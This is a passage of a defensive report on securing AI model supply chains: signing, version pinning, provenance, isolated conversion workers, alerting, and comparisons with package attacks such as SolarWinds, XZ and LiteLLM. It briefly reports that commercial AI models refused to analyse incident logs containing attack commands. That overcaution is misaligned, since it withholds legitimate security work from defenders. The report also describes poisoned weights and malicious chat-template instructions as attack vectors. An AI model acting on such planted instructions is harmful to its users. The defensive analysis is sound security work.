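A safetensors file can't run code, but the format doesn't show whether someone has replaced the file since a company tested it. Hashes, pinned versions and signatures deal with that problem. Isolation limits what a payload can reach if it runs anyway.

### How to tell whether a model has changed

A cryptographic hash is a checksum that identifies a file's exact contents. SHA-256, a common choice for models, produces a 256-bit hash for a file of any size. Changing a single weight gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.

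A matching hash shows only that two files are identical. It is useless if the user downloads the file and its hash from the same compromised repository, because the attacker could have replaced both. The expected hash has to come from somewhere the attacker can't write to, such as the company's own record of what it approved.

Pinning means requesting one fixed version. Hugging Face keeps each model in a Git repository, where every change creates a commit with its own identifier. The Transformers library lets the user specify a branch, a tag or a commit when loading a model. A branch moves with each new commit, and the publisher can move a tag too, so only the full commit identifier fixes the version.

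The publisher signs the hashes of the model's files with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the digital signature.

Suppose a bank approves version A of a model on Monday. On Thursday, a thief with a stolen access token uploads version B, which contains a payload. An attacker could realistically obtain such a token. *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, 2026) reports 221,303 working credentials in the hub's public datasets, including some that gave permission to change widely used software.

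| How the bank loads the model | What happens after Thursday |
|---|---|
| Latest version, no checks | The next server without a saved copy downloads B and may run the payload |
| Pinned to A's commit | The server still gets A |
| Latest version, with a required signature from the publisher | The check fails and B doesn't load, unless the thief also controls the signing key |

Pinning a model's version blocks later malicious changes even when the publisher is the attacker. Pinning an early version of a Mir2k model, for example, would have kept out the poisoned template that came later. But a pin also preserves whatever the approved version contained, which in that case included the hidden Windows program, and it keeps out later fixes.

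Pinning also protects against reused account names. If an attacker recreates a deleted repository under the same name, loading the pinned commit either fails because the commit doesn't exist there or returns the original files.

Signing is more useful than version pinning when a bank wants a new version of a model that it has never seen. But an attacker could upload an old version with a known flaw, and its signature would still be valid. The attacker could also delete the signature, so the bank's software has to reject unsigned models instead of checking signatures only when it finds them. The bank can combine the two methods by checking the signature when it chooses a version and then pinning that version.

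A version pin in a loading command can fail if the library doesn't apply it to some files, as happened when Transformers fetched repository code. A company can avoid this by copying the approved files to its own storage and checking their hashes there.

### Few projects seem to check

Models change often enough for pinning to matter. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) examined 52,227 models and found that about a third had changes to their weights files. Most of these changes were presumably corrections or further training, but anyone who loaded the latest version got them.

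*Software Dependencies 2.0* (Yasmin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) examined 401 open-source projects that use pretrained models. Developers specified the models inconsistently across code, settings and documentation, with limited version control. Only 21.2% of the projects documented their models outside the code, so finding out which models a project uses often requires reading its code.

Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, looked for software that used models Protect AI had flagged. Of 16,977 flagged models, 3,757 appeared in at least one project, across more than 5,000 repositories. The researchers converted 1,156 Python files into data-flow graphs and searched them for recurring patterns of model use. None of the patterns they found included a check of the model's origin.

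Such scanners raise many false alarms, so many of the flagged models are probably harmless, and the 5,000 projects should not all be counted as compromised. The missing checks are more informative, although the method could overlook a check in a separate deployment system. The method also looks for common patterns, so it might miss a few careful projects.

### What a valid signature proves

A malicious model can have a valid signature. The signature proves that somebody with the signing key signed the files, but not that the signer is honest, the training data was clean or the files are safe to open. The person behind Mir2k could have signed every model, and the signatures would have verified.

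The user therefore has to decide in advance whose signature to accept. A program that accepted any valid signature would also accept an attacker's. IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* gives instructions for checking the company's Granite language models, which for Granite 4.2 and earlier include confirming that the signer was a particular IBM email identity.

An attacker who steals a model-signing key could use it to sign malicious models, and the signatures would pass every check. Intruders at Hugging Face stole a signing key in July 2026, though it signed identity tokens rather than models. trackr.live recommends keeping model-signing keys in a service that signs on request and never releases the private key.

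Keeping the signing key inside a signing service prevents attackers from copying it, but an attacker who takes over a program with unlimited access to the service can use it to sign anything. trackr.live therefore suggests a separate signer that checks each request against fixed rules. For models, a rule could require evidence that the file has passed the company's approval process.

### OpenSSF model signing

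A model usually consists of several files, and signing only the weights leaves the chat template and repository code unprotected. In June 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a common format for signing all of these files together. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works.

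The signing program computes a hash for each file and lists the hashes in a manifest. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that each entry pairs a file's path with its hash. The program then signs the manifest and stores the signature in a separate file, which leaves the model unchanged. To verify the model, the user's software computes the hashes again and compares them with those in the signed manifest.

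IBM tells users to make sure that nobody has added, removed or modified files before they verify a Granite model. Verification would fail if someone had changed a template or added a Python file, unless the user had told the software to ignore the added file.

Publishers can sign artifacts with keys they already have, certificates from a company's own system, or Sigstore, a signing service for open-source software. With Sigstore's keyless method, the publisher logs in with an existing account and receives a short-lived certificate. The service records the signature in a public log, which the publisher can check for signatures they didn't make.

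Some large publishers have adopted the format:

- NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*.
- IBM released signed Granite 4.0 models in October 2025, as Crouse (2025), in *IBM Releases Open-Source Granite 4.0 Generative AI*, reports. From Granite 5.0 it uses certificates instead of Sigstore, and it still calls signing an experimental feature.
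- Google (2025) said it planned to build signing into hubs' upload systems and machine-learning frameworks, so that developers wouldn't have to change their own code.

Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), released that October, is still labelled "alpha". Signatures also offer no protection unless users check them, and the code that Nguyen and colleagues studied suggests few do.

The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), which is among the more specific industry guidance, describes three levels of adoption. A company first signs complete models, then links each model's signature to those of the models and other artifacts it was built from. At the third level, the company adds signed statements about the model that software can check automatically against the company's rules.

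### Build provenance and bills of materials

A publisher's signature does not show how a model was made. If an attacker changes the weights after training but before signing, the publisher will sign the altered version. Build provenance is a signed record of how a file was made, including which process produced it and from which inputs.

SLSA, now at version 1.2, specifies provenance records and protections for the systems that make them, with levels that offer increasingly strong guarantees. Its developers designed it for ordinary software, and Google (2023) proposed applying both it and Sigstore to models. *SLSA for Models*, a proof of concept, generates provenance for models trained on GitHub Actions or Google's cloud, and suggests that serving systems check it before they accept a model.

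Such a check would reject a file that an attacker built on a laptop and uploaded with a stolen token, even if the file had a convincing name. It wouldn't reject a model that the official process trained on poisoned data. It would also miss a malicious checkpoint that an insider planted in the training run, unless the record covered checkpoints and someone compared the planted checkpoint with the record.

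Provenance is harder to produce for models than for most software. Training may take weeks on a private cluster, with restarts and manual changes, and almost nobody can afford to repeat it to check the result. A talk listed by OpenSSF (2026) for October 2026 described models as still outside the established provenance frameworks. It pointed to fragmented records of data and model history, unverifiable training environments, unsigned models, and pipeline logs that somebody could alter without detection.

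A bill of materials lists the components of a product, which for a model include its base model, datasets and software libraries. It is most useful after someone discovers a malicious artifact, when a company has to find every product that contains it, but it doesn't prevent a payload from running. Without these records, the search takes substantial research. Nguyen and colleagues traced one flagged text classifier to 449 code repositories, 24 fine-tuned models and 82 applications on Hugging Face.

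Records of base models and training data are often missing. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) covered 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face, of which 29.6% had a base model listed and 7.1% had a training dataset listed. A missing base model isn't always an omission, because some models have none, but every trained model has training data that could be listed.

Entries in a bill of materials can also be false. CycloneDX and SPDX, the two main formats, record a model's ancestry without cryptographic proof, as Sharif points out in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force. An attacker who copies a popular model's description can copy its list of datasets too. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) argues for combining bills of materials with signed claims about training and release that a deployment pipeline can enforce.

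### Isolating the machine that opens a model

A company that loads or converts an untrusted model should expect that its code might run. Rapid7's *What Happened Between OpenAI and Hugging Face?* (2026) advises giving the workers that do this few permissions and separating them from the rest of the network. Each restriction removes a particular kind of access:

| Restriction | What a payload loses | What it may still do |
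|---|---|---|
| A new worker for each artifact, destroyed afterwards | A lasting foothold and other users' files | Anything it can finish during the job |
| No stored secrets and no access to the metadata service | Keys that work on other systems | Read and alter the artifact in the worker |
| Outgoing connections only to approved addresses | Direct contact with the attacker, and further downloads | Hide data in the job's output |
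| Credentials for one input and one output location | Other teams' models and data | Corrupt that one output |
| No write access to the registry | A way to infect machines that fetch models from it | Produce a bad file that a reviewer might approve |

Destroying the worker also removes files that a library leaves behind. CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026), a notice from a vulnerability centre at Carnegie Mellon University, describes a flaw in versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1. The library saved a Python file from the model's repository before the user had said whether they trusted the code. It didn't run the file without permission, but the file stayed on disk even if the user refused.

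Blocking known malicious addresses isn't enough to control outgoing traffic, because the July intruders used ordinary public sites, as OpenAI confirms. A conversion worker doesn't need access to such sites, so an administrator can allow it to connect only to the storage that holds its input and output. Intruders can still send data out through the output if the submitter can download it immediately, which is how the July intruders received their results. Holding the output until someone has checked it makes this slower and easier to notice.

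Some jobs need a credential, and Tailscale describes two ways to avoid leaving a permanent one in the worker. A vault can keep the permanent key and issue temporary ones, although Tailscale concedes that this takes a lot of work to set up and maintain. Alternatively, a proxy can add the credential to the worker's requests as it forwards them, so the worker never holds the credential. Tailscale sells such a proxy. A payload could still send requests through the proxy while the job runs, so the proxy has to limit which requests it accepts.

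After the July intrusion, Hugging Face made several changes of this kind. The table lists them beside the steps of the attack. One comes from noze, which reports that the company blocked the metadata service for all the cluster's pods only after the incident.

| Change | Step it addresses |
|---|---|
| Closed the two flaws in the dataset loader | Reading the worker's files and running code in it |
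| Blocked pods from the metadata service | Taking the node's cloud identity |
| Tightened admission controls, the rules on which pods a cluster accepts | Creating a privileged pod, if the new rules forbid it |
| Rebuilt nodes and replaced credentials | Returning with access gained earlier |
| Arranged for serious alerts to reach an engineer within minutes on any day | Working undisturbed over a weekend |

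Only the first change addresses how an intruder gets in, and the others limit what an intruder can do afterward. The list is evidence of what one operator considered inadequate after an attack, but not of how well the new controls work.

### Unusual behaviour while a model loads

Loading a model is a predictable job. The process reads large files, fills memory and perhaps starts using a GPU. Elastic recommends alerts for four kinds of activity that don't belong there:

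- The worker starts a shell, a download tool or a program that decodes hidden data.
- It collects credentials from environment variables or cloud settings.
- Somebody uses those credentials to log in from a new place or to read stored secrets.
- A recently created program contacts an unusual address, often after encoding data.

Elastic advises teams to keep these alerts on even for trusted programs, because a payload runs inside them. Some harmless activity looks similar, such as certain libraries starting a compiler the first time a model runs, so a team has to learn what its own models normally do. Uploading to a hub is normal for a conversion service but suspicious for an inference server. Even on a conversion service, an upload to an unfamiliar account deserves attention, since the ARTEX payload sent stolen passwords to a repository on Hugging Face.

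An alert for new shells would have missed the start of the July attack, when the loader itself read the worker's secrets. Rapid7 suggests looking for unexpected reads of environment variables, metadata services and secret stores. Detecting these reads requires logging file access and network requests as well as new processes.

Other signs appear in the cluster's logs. The intruders chose their next step using a Kubernetes request that lists what the caller may do. trackr.live recommends spending a couple of weeks recording which programs normally make this request, then alerting on any others, especially when requests for tokens or secrets follow. Alerting on every token request would be useless because ordinary pods constantly renew their tokens. Amazon's managed version of Kubernetes has the necessary audit log off by default, so a team may discover during an incident that it has no record.

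A language model that sorts security alerts helped Hugging Face spot the intrusion. When the company investigated, commercial AI models refused to analyse logs full of attack commands, so it ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own servers. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, because the intruders had encoded the rest.

Elastic tested its own alert-sorting product by replaying the intrusion with mock data based on public accounts. The company doesn't claim that its rules would catch every variant, and replaying a known attack provides little evidence of how well the product would detect a new one or how often it would raise false alarms.

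### A pipeline with an approval gate

A company can combine these controls by separating the machines that open untrusted models from those that approve and deploy them. The bank's pipeline might work as follows:

1. An engineer requests a model by its repository name and full commit identifier.
2. A download worker copies the files without opening them and records their hashes. If the publisher signs its models, the worker checks the signature against the expected identity.
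3. Scanners examine the files. The pipeline rejects pickle files and repository code unless someone has approved an exception.
4. An isolated worker converts the model if necessary, tests it and places the result in a holding area.
5. A reviewer checks the origin, the test results and any changes to the chat template. A separate service then signs the hashes of the approved files and copies those files to the registry.
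6. The inference server accepts models only from the registry and checks the bank's signature just before loading them.

Conversion changes the model's files, so the publisher's signature no longer matches and the bank needs its own. The signing service never opens the model, which keeps a payload away from the key. The last step includes a check because someone could alter the registry after approval. At Hugging Face, the intruders had permission to propose a change through a pull request, but rules that applied when the build system ran prevented it from becoming an attack on the company's software.

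This pipeline would stop a change made after approval and contain most payloads that run during conversion. It would not reliably stop poisoned weights or a template instruction that the reviewer overlooked, because the bank would sign those too.

Large models make each step slower and take more storage. NVIDIA's catalogue includes a version of Llama 3.1 that takes up 131.43 GB. Computing its hashes takes a little over two minutes at an assumed reading speed of 1 GB per second. Keeping both the original and a converted copy of the same size takes about 263 GB. Computing the hashes during the download avoids reading the whole model again at that stage, but the inference server still has to check its own copy.

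Isolating models costs more when they need GPUs. Containers that share a GPU also rely on the same driver, a large piece of software with high privileges, and a flaw in it could let a payload escape. Giving every untrusted model its own virtual machine and GPU is safer but leaves costly hardware idle between jobs. Conversion often needs no GPU, because an ordinary processor can copy arrays into another format, so the bank could reserve the separate GPUs for testing.

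Researchers who try dozens of models a week won't wait for a reviewer each time. In Tailscale's words, "When security requires work, people don't do it." The bank could give them an isolated environment that has no customer data or production credentials, let them load almost anything there, and require approval only before a model leaves.

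## Comparison with attacks on software packages

Programmers build most software partly from packages, which are bundles of code shared by other people. They usually download these from a registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Attacks through packages and other ordinary software have caused far more confirmed harm than attacks through models. Package attacks also threaten many people who use models, because the software that loads a model is made of packages.

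### Three attacks on ordinary software

In 2020 Russian spies got into US government networks through Orion, a network-management product from the Texas company SolarWinds. *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), a report from the US Government Accountability Office, dates the break-in at SolarWinds to as early as January 2019. The intruders put a backdoor, a program that gives an attacker remote access, into a genuine version of Orion.

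The spies behind the SolarWinds attack inserted their backdoor through the build system, which turns source code into the finished product. SolarWinds told regulators that the backdoor wasn't in its source code repository, according to Ars Technica, so reviewing all the code there would not have revealed it. Nearly 18,000 customers received the update, according to GAO, but the spies pursued only a smaller group of valuable targets. *U.S. still unraveling 'sophisticated' hack of 9 government agencies* (Fox, 2021) reported that by February 2021, US officials had counted at least nine federal agencies and about 100 companies whose files and email the spies could read.

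Over several years, a person or group using the name Jia Tan became a maintainer of XZ Utils, a compression tool included in many Linux distributions, and gained the right to publish its releases. The attacker then put a backdoor in versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1. Fedora, Debian and several other distributions had carried the compromised package by the time it was discovered on 28 March 2024, according to CNCF's *Malicious maintainer introduces sophisticated backdoor in xz*.

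According to TechTarget, the backdoor was in the release archives but not in the Git version of the code. Jia Tan had signed those archives. Lasse Collin, the other maintainer, confirmed this in a statement that Solar Designer (2024) copied to a security mailing list in *Re*.

In September 2025, a self-replicating worm called Shai-Hulud spread through npm packages. When a developer installed an infected package, the worm stole credentials from the machine and published them on GitHub. It used stolen publishing credentials to infect more packages. Krebs on Security (2025) counted at least 187 infected packages on 16 September, and a week later CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025) reported more than 500.

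GAO defines a software supply chain attack as one in which an attacker infiltrates a vendor's network and corrupts the software before it reaches customers. The SolarWinds attack fits that definition, but Jia Tan worked on XZ openly, and the worm used developers' own accounts.

### The main differences

| | Software package | Model artifact |
|---|---|---|
| When code runs | During installation, on import, or whenever Python starts | When someone loads or runs the model |
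| What people can read | Source code, but not compiled or disguised code | Pickle instructions, repository code and templates, but not weights |
| How a compromise spreads | Installers fetch dependencies automatically | People copy, convert and fine-tune the model |
| How users pin a version | A version number, ideally with file hashes | A full commit identifier, or the hash of a stored copy |
| What a signature covers | The release, and sometimes the process that published it | The model's files, if the publisher signs them |
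| What the victim's machine often holds | Source code, cloud keys and publishing tokens | Cloud keys, training data, customers' requests and GPUs |
| How a bad release is recalled | The registry blocks it and advisories list the bad versions | The hub disables the repository, but copies and descendants remain |

Installing a package can be enough to run its code. In a 2026 wave of the Shai-Hulud worm, JFrog found more than 170 infected npm packages that ran a script during installation, and two PyPI packages that ran code when a program imported them. A model file does nothing until someone loads it, so a company can scan or convert it first. An engineer who uses the usual Transformers command loses that chance, because the command downloads and loads the model in one step.

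### Are models harder to inspect?

Nobody can read billions of weights and tell what a model will do, which makes poisoned weights very hard to find. Code payloads are easier to look for because the weights don't execute. In a PyTorch file, the instructions are in one small pickle, and a tool can list the callables that the pickle references. Repository code and chat templates are ordinary text that people can read.

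A company can forbid the executable parts of a model by accepting only safetensors files, refusing repository code and supplying its own chat template. It cannot do the same with software packages, because people install a package for its code.

Package code is readable in principle, but reading the public source wouldn't have revealed the SolarWinds backdoor, and the XZ release differed from the code in Git. The npm packages in the 2026 wave contained a large, obfuscated JavaScript payload. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) advises projects to refuse compiled and other opaque files from contributors, and notes that part of the XZ attack was hidden in a binary archive.

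A code payload is usually easier to find in a model than in a package, unless a team turns on trust_remote_code, which lets the repository's Python files do anything a package's code can. The advantage also doesn't apply to a chat template whose payload is a plain English instruction, because it contains no dangerous function to forbid.

### Do fine-tuned models inherit a payload?

Packages depend on other packages, which have dependencies of their own, and the installer fetches them all. A compromised package can therefore reach people who have never heard of it. Thousands of models may descend from one popular base model, but a malicious payload in the base model does not necessarily spread to them as it would through package dependencies. A fine-tuned model is generally a copy made at one moment, and not every payload gets into the copy.

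A call in a pickle file usually disappears when someone saves the model again. Loading the file builds an object in memory, and saving that object writes a new set of instructions. For example, loading the harmless file that calls len on "abc" gives the number 3, and saving that result produces a file that contains 3 and no call to len. Someone who fine-tunes a malicious checkpoint runs the payload on their own machine, but the new weights file normally doesn't include it.

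Other payloads are part of what the user saves:

| Where the payload is | After fine-tuning and saving | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A call in a pickle file | Usually gone | Python writes new instructions from the object in memory |
| Repository code | Usually stays | The new model needs the same code to build its architecture |
| A Keras Lambda layer | Stays | The function is part of the model |
| A chat template | Usually stays | People tend to keep the template the model was trained with |
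| Data after the last tensor in GGUF | Gone if software rebuilds the file | The software copies only the parts it reads |
| Altered weights | May stay | Further training may not undo the change |

A running pickle payload could also survive by infecting other checkpoints on the disk or changing how the program saves models. That would make it a worm like Shai-Hulud, but none of the malicious models found on Hugging Face is known to have spread this way.

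Chat templates are the payload most likely to pass from model to model. Fogel and colleagues counted few distinct templates, which suggests that people often copy them, but the count doesn't show how many copies came from a parent model and how many from a shared tool.

Some models have dependencies, as software packages do. Anyone who uses an adapter must also load its base model, along with any malicious payload it contains. A model's configuration can also refer to Python code in another repository. A later change to that code affects every model whose configuration refers to it without pinning a commit.

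In other cases, neither an attack on the base model nor a correction to it affects the descendants if it comes after fine-tuning. If the base model turns out to be malicious, somebody has to examine each descendant to learn whether it inherited anything harmful.

### Package attacks on machine-learning users

In December 2022, an attacker used a technique called dependency confusion against people testing new versions of PyTorch. The test versions depended on a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch's developers kept in their own index. The attacker uploaded another package with that name to PyPI, and the installer downloaded it instead of the real one.

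The fake package collected SSH keys and up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder. PyTorch says the package affected Linux users who installed a test version of PyTorch with pip between 25 and 30 December, but not users of stable releases. Its code ran only if a program imported the triton package, which PyTorch didn't do by default. The uploader denied malicious intent and said they had deleted the data, according to Wiz (2022).

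In slopsquatting, an attacker registers a package name that language models tend to invent when they write code, then waits for someone to install it. This should be harder on Hugging Face because a model's full name includes the publisher's account name. If a language model invents a model name under a real company's account, only someone with access to that account can publish a model there, so the attacker needs the language model to invent an unused account name as well.

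In December 2024, a different kind of attack hit Ultralytics, which publishes the YOLO models and the library that runs them. The attacker put a command in a GitHub branch name, and the project's automated system ran it. *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024) reports that this let the attacker add a cryptocurrency miner to two releases. Two more malicious releases appeared after the developers had removed the first two.

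In the first two releases, the miner started when a program created a YOLO model, so a user could load a clean weights file and still run the attacker's code. Schulz and colleagues found no sign of a malicious model in the attack. Some people had suspected the model files because scanners on Hugging Face flagged several of them, but Schulz and colleagues traced those alerts to a harmless use of getattr.

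The largest known package attack on machine-learning users was the compromise of LiteLLM in March 2026. LiteLLM is a library that connects applications to language models from different companies, so the machines that run it often hold valuable keys. A criminal group called TeamPCP had already compromised Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's build system used. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says credentials stolen through Trivy probably gave the attackers access to the library's publishing system. On 24 March they uploaded two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI.

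Both versions searched for cloud keys, SSH keys, database passwords and Kubernetes tokens. In version 1.82.7, the payload ran when a program imported one part of LiteLLM. Version 1.82.8 added a file that Python reads whenever it starts, as The CyberSec Guru's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* explains. Any Python program in the same environment could trigger the theft, even if it never used LiteLLM.

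PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists more than 119,000 downloads of the two versions in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before PyPI blocked them. LiteLLM says they were available for about 40 minutes. At the package's usual rate of roughly 1,700 installs a minute, there would have been only about 68,000 downloads in 40 minutes, so PyPI's longer period is more plausible.

A month later, an npm package used Hugging Face to distribute malware and store stolen files. The package, js-logger-pack, appeared to be a logging tool. During installation it downloaded a program for Windows, macOS or Linux from a Hugging Face repository. The program recorded keystrokes, copied the clipboard and, on the attacker's command, uploaded files to private Hugging Face datasets (Satou, 2026, *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend*).

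The attack involved no model, and the victims didn't have to work in machine learning. The attacker put an executive's name on some of the commits. Satou thinks this was an attempt to frame the executive, since anyone can type any author name into a Git commit.

In June 2026, Amazon's scanner found a PyPI package, extra-huggingface, that was presented as part of Hugging Face's software but contained a remote-access program, according to OSV's *MAL-2026-6489* (2026).

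### Versions, signatures and recalls

LiteLLM's official container image was not affected by the attack because it used a pinned version of the package. PyPI estimates that between 40% and 50% of LiteLLM installs were unpinned. The package normally has about 1,700 installs a minute, or 258,000 in 152 minutes, and the 119,000 installs of the malicious versions are 46% of that. The estimate assumes that installs continued at their usual rate and that everyone without a pin received a malicious version.

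Pinning a Hugging Face repository to a commit identifier is stronger than pinning a package to a version number, which doesn't fix the exact files. PyPI recommends lock files that also record each file's hash. Until July 2026, someone with a stolen token could add a new file to an old PyPI release. PyPI now refuses new files for releases more than 14 days old, according to a PyPI statement quoted by Willison (2026).

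Package users can also wait before installing newly published versions. PyPI gives three days as an example, and the FBI's *Cyber Criminal Group TeamPCP* (2026) suggests seven. Either delay would have kept out the malicious LiteLLM versions, which were first reported after 79 minutes. However, waiting also delays security fixes unless the user makes an exception for them.

Waiting before downloading a new release would be less reliable for models than for packages, because fewer people may notice a problem. The anthfu repositories linked to the fake Privacy Filter were on Hugging Face for almost two weeks before HiddenLayer found the campaign. A seven-day delay wouldn't have protected anyone who downloaded them after the first week.

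Signatures didn't stop the attacks on XZ or SolarWinds. Jia Tan was authorized to sign XZ releases, and the malicious Orion updates were also signed, according to isotope13's *Solarwinds Orion*, an entry in an online catalogue of attacks.

PyPI's attestations, signed records of how a release reached the registry, were more useful in the Ultralytics attack. They showed that the first two malicious releases had come through the project's normal publishing process, which led investigators to the build system. The attacker uploaded the other two directly with an old access token, so those had no attestations. An installer that required attestations would have rejected these two but accepted the first two. Provenance for models is limited in the same way, because a malicious model published through a compromised build system would also have valid records.

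PyPI can quarantine a project, which stops most people from installing it while somebody investigates (PyPI (2024), *Project Quarantine*). Hugging Face can disable a repository just as quickly, and did so on the same day in the ARTEX case. But remaining copies of a bad package are often easier to find than copies of a bad model, because lock files and installation logs record the package's version, while many projects have no separate list of their models.

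Recalling a malicious package or model does not make stolen credentials safe. The FBI warns that criminals working with TeamPCP may use them long after the original attack, so victims have to replace every credential the payload could read.

### How the harm compares

The table lists each attack's known reach and confirmed harm separately.

| Attack | Known reach | Confirmed harm |
|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Nearly 18,000 customers received the update | At least nine US agencies and about 100 companies |
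| npm worm, 2025 | More than 500 packages | Stolen credentials published on GitHub |
| Ultralytics, 2024 | 34 internet addresses in incomplete logs | Miners on users' machines, and some Google Colab accounts banned |
| LiteLLM, 2026 | More than 119,000 downloads | A breach at Mercor, and stolen files linked to about 2,500 organisations |
| Imitation Qwen2 models, 2026 | More than 32,000 downloads | Nine machines seen mining, and about $5,000 in cryptocurrency |
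| Fake Privacy Filter, 2026 | About 244,000 downloads, probably inflated | No published count of victims |

Mercor, which supplies training data to AI developers, was the first organisation to confirm that it was a victim of TeamPCP's campaign, according to SANS (2026). It described itself as "one of thousands of companies" affected through LiteLLM. Another criminal group, Lapsus$, claims to have taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data. Mercor hadn't confirmed that claim when Nolan (2026) reported it.

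CloudSEK's *FBI FLASH-20260702-01 Explained* (2026) describes more than 2,500 organisations and about 434,000 build pipelines as potentially exposed in the LiteLLM incident, and stresses that exposure isn't the same as compromise. The 434,000 figure seems to count files rather than pipelines. The CyberSec Guru reports that the company Hudson Rock found 433,909 files in an archive of stolen data, including 118,829 from build machines. Hudson Rock linked those to 2,488 company domains.

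Despite that uncertainty, package attacks have done more confirmed damage than attacks through models. Part of the difference may be that package attacks are easier to detect. PyPI received 13 reports about LiteLLM from users within hours, and researchers later obtained files that the attackers had stolen. Nobody has published a similar archive of files stolen through a malicious model, so those thefts may be harder to see. Researchers have also watched package registries for longer.

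Better detection is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because the largest package attacks reached people who already used the software. LiteLLM's users install it 15 to 20 million times a week, and many received the malicious version without choosing a new package. In the known criminal campaigns on Hugging Face, attackers published new repositories and had to persuade people to try them. PyPI notes that most malware on its registry also arrives in new packages, so those packages are a fairer comparison for malicious models than LiteLLM or SolarWinds.

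Attackers also have more incentive to target packages, because package code often runs on build machines that hold publishing tokens. Logs from one Ultralytics release covered about 50 Linux runs in 43 seconds, 44 of them on GitHub's automated build service. A stolen token can let the attacker infect another package and reach its users. A GPU server that runs models is useful for mining cryptocurrency, but there is usually less reason to store a publishing token on it.

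An attacker who stole the token for a popular model could reach a large number of existing users, but many of them would load safetensors with trust_remote_code off, so replacing the weights wouldn't run code on their machines. The attacker would have to rely on the chat template, poisoned weights, or users with less safe settings. An attacker who takes over a package doesn't have this restriction, because the package's users already expect to run its code.
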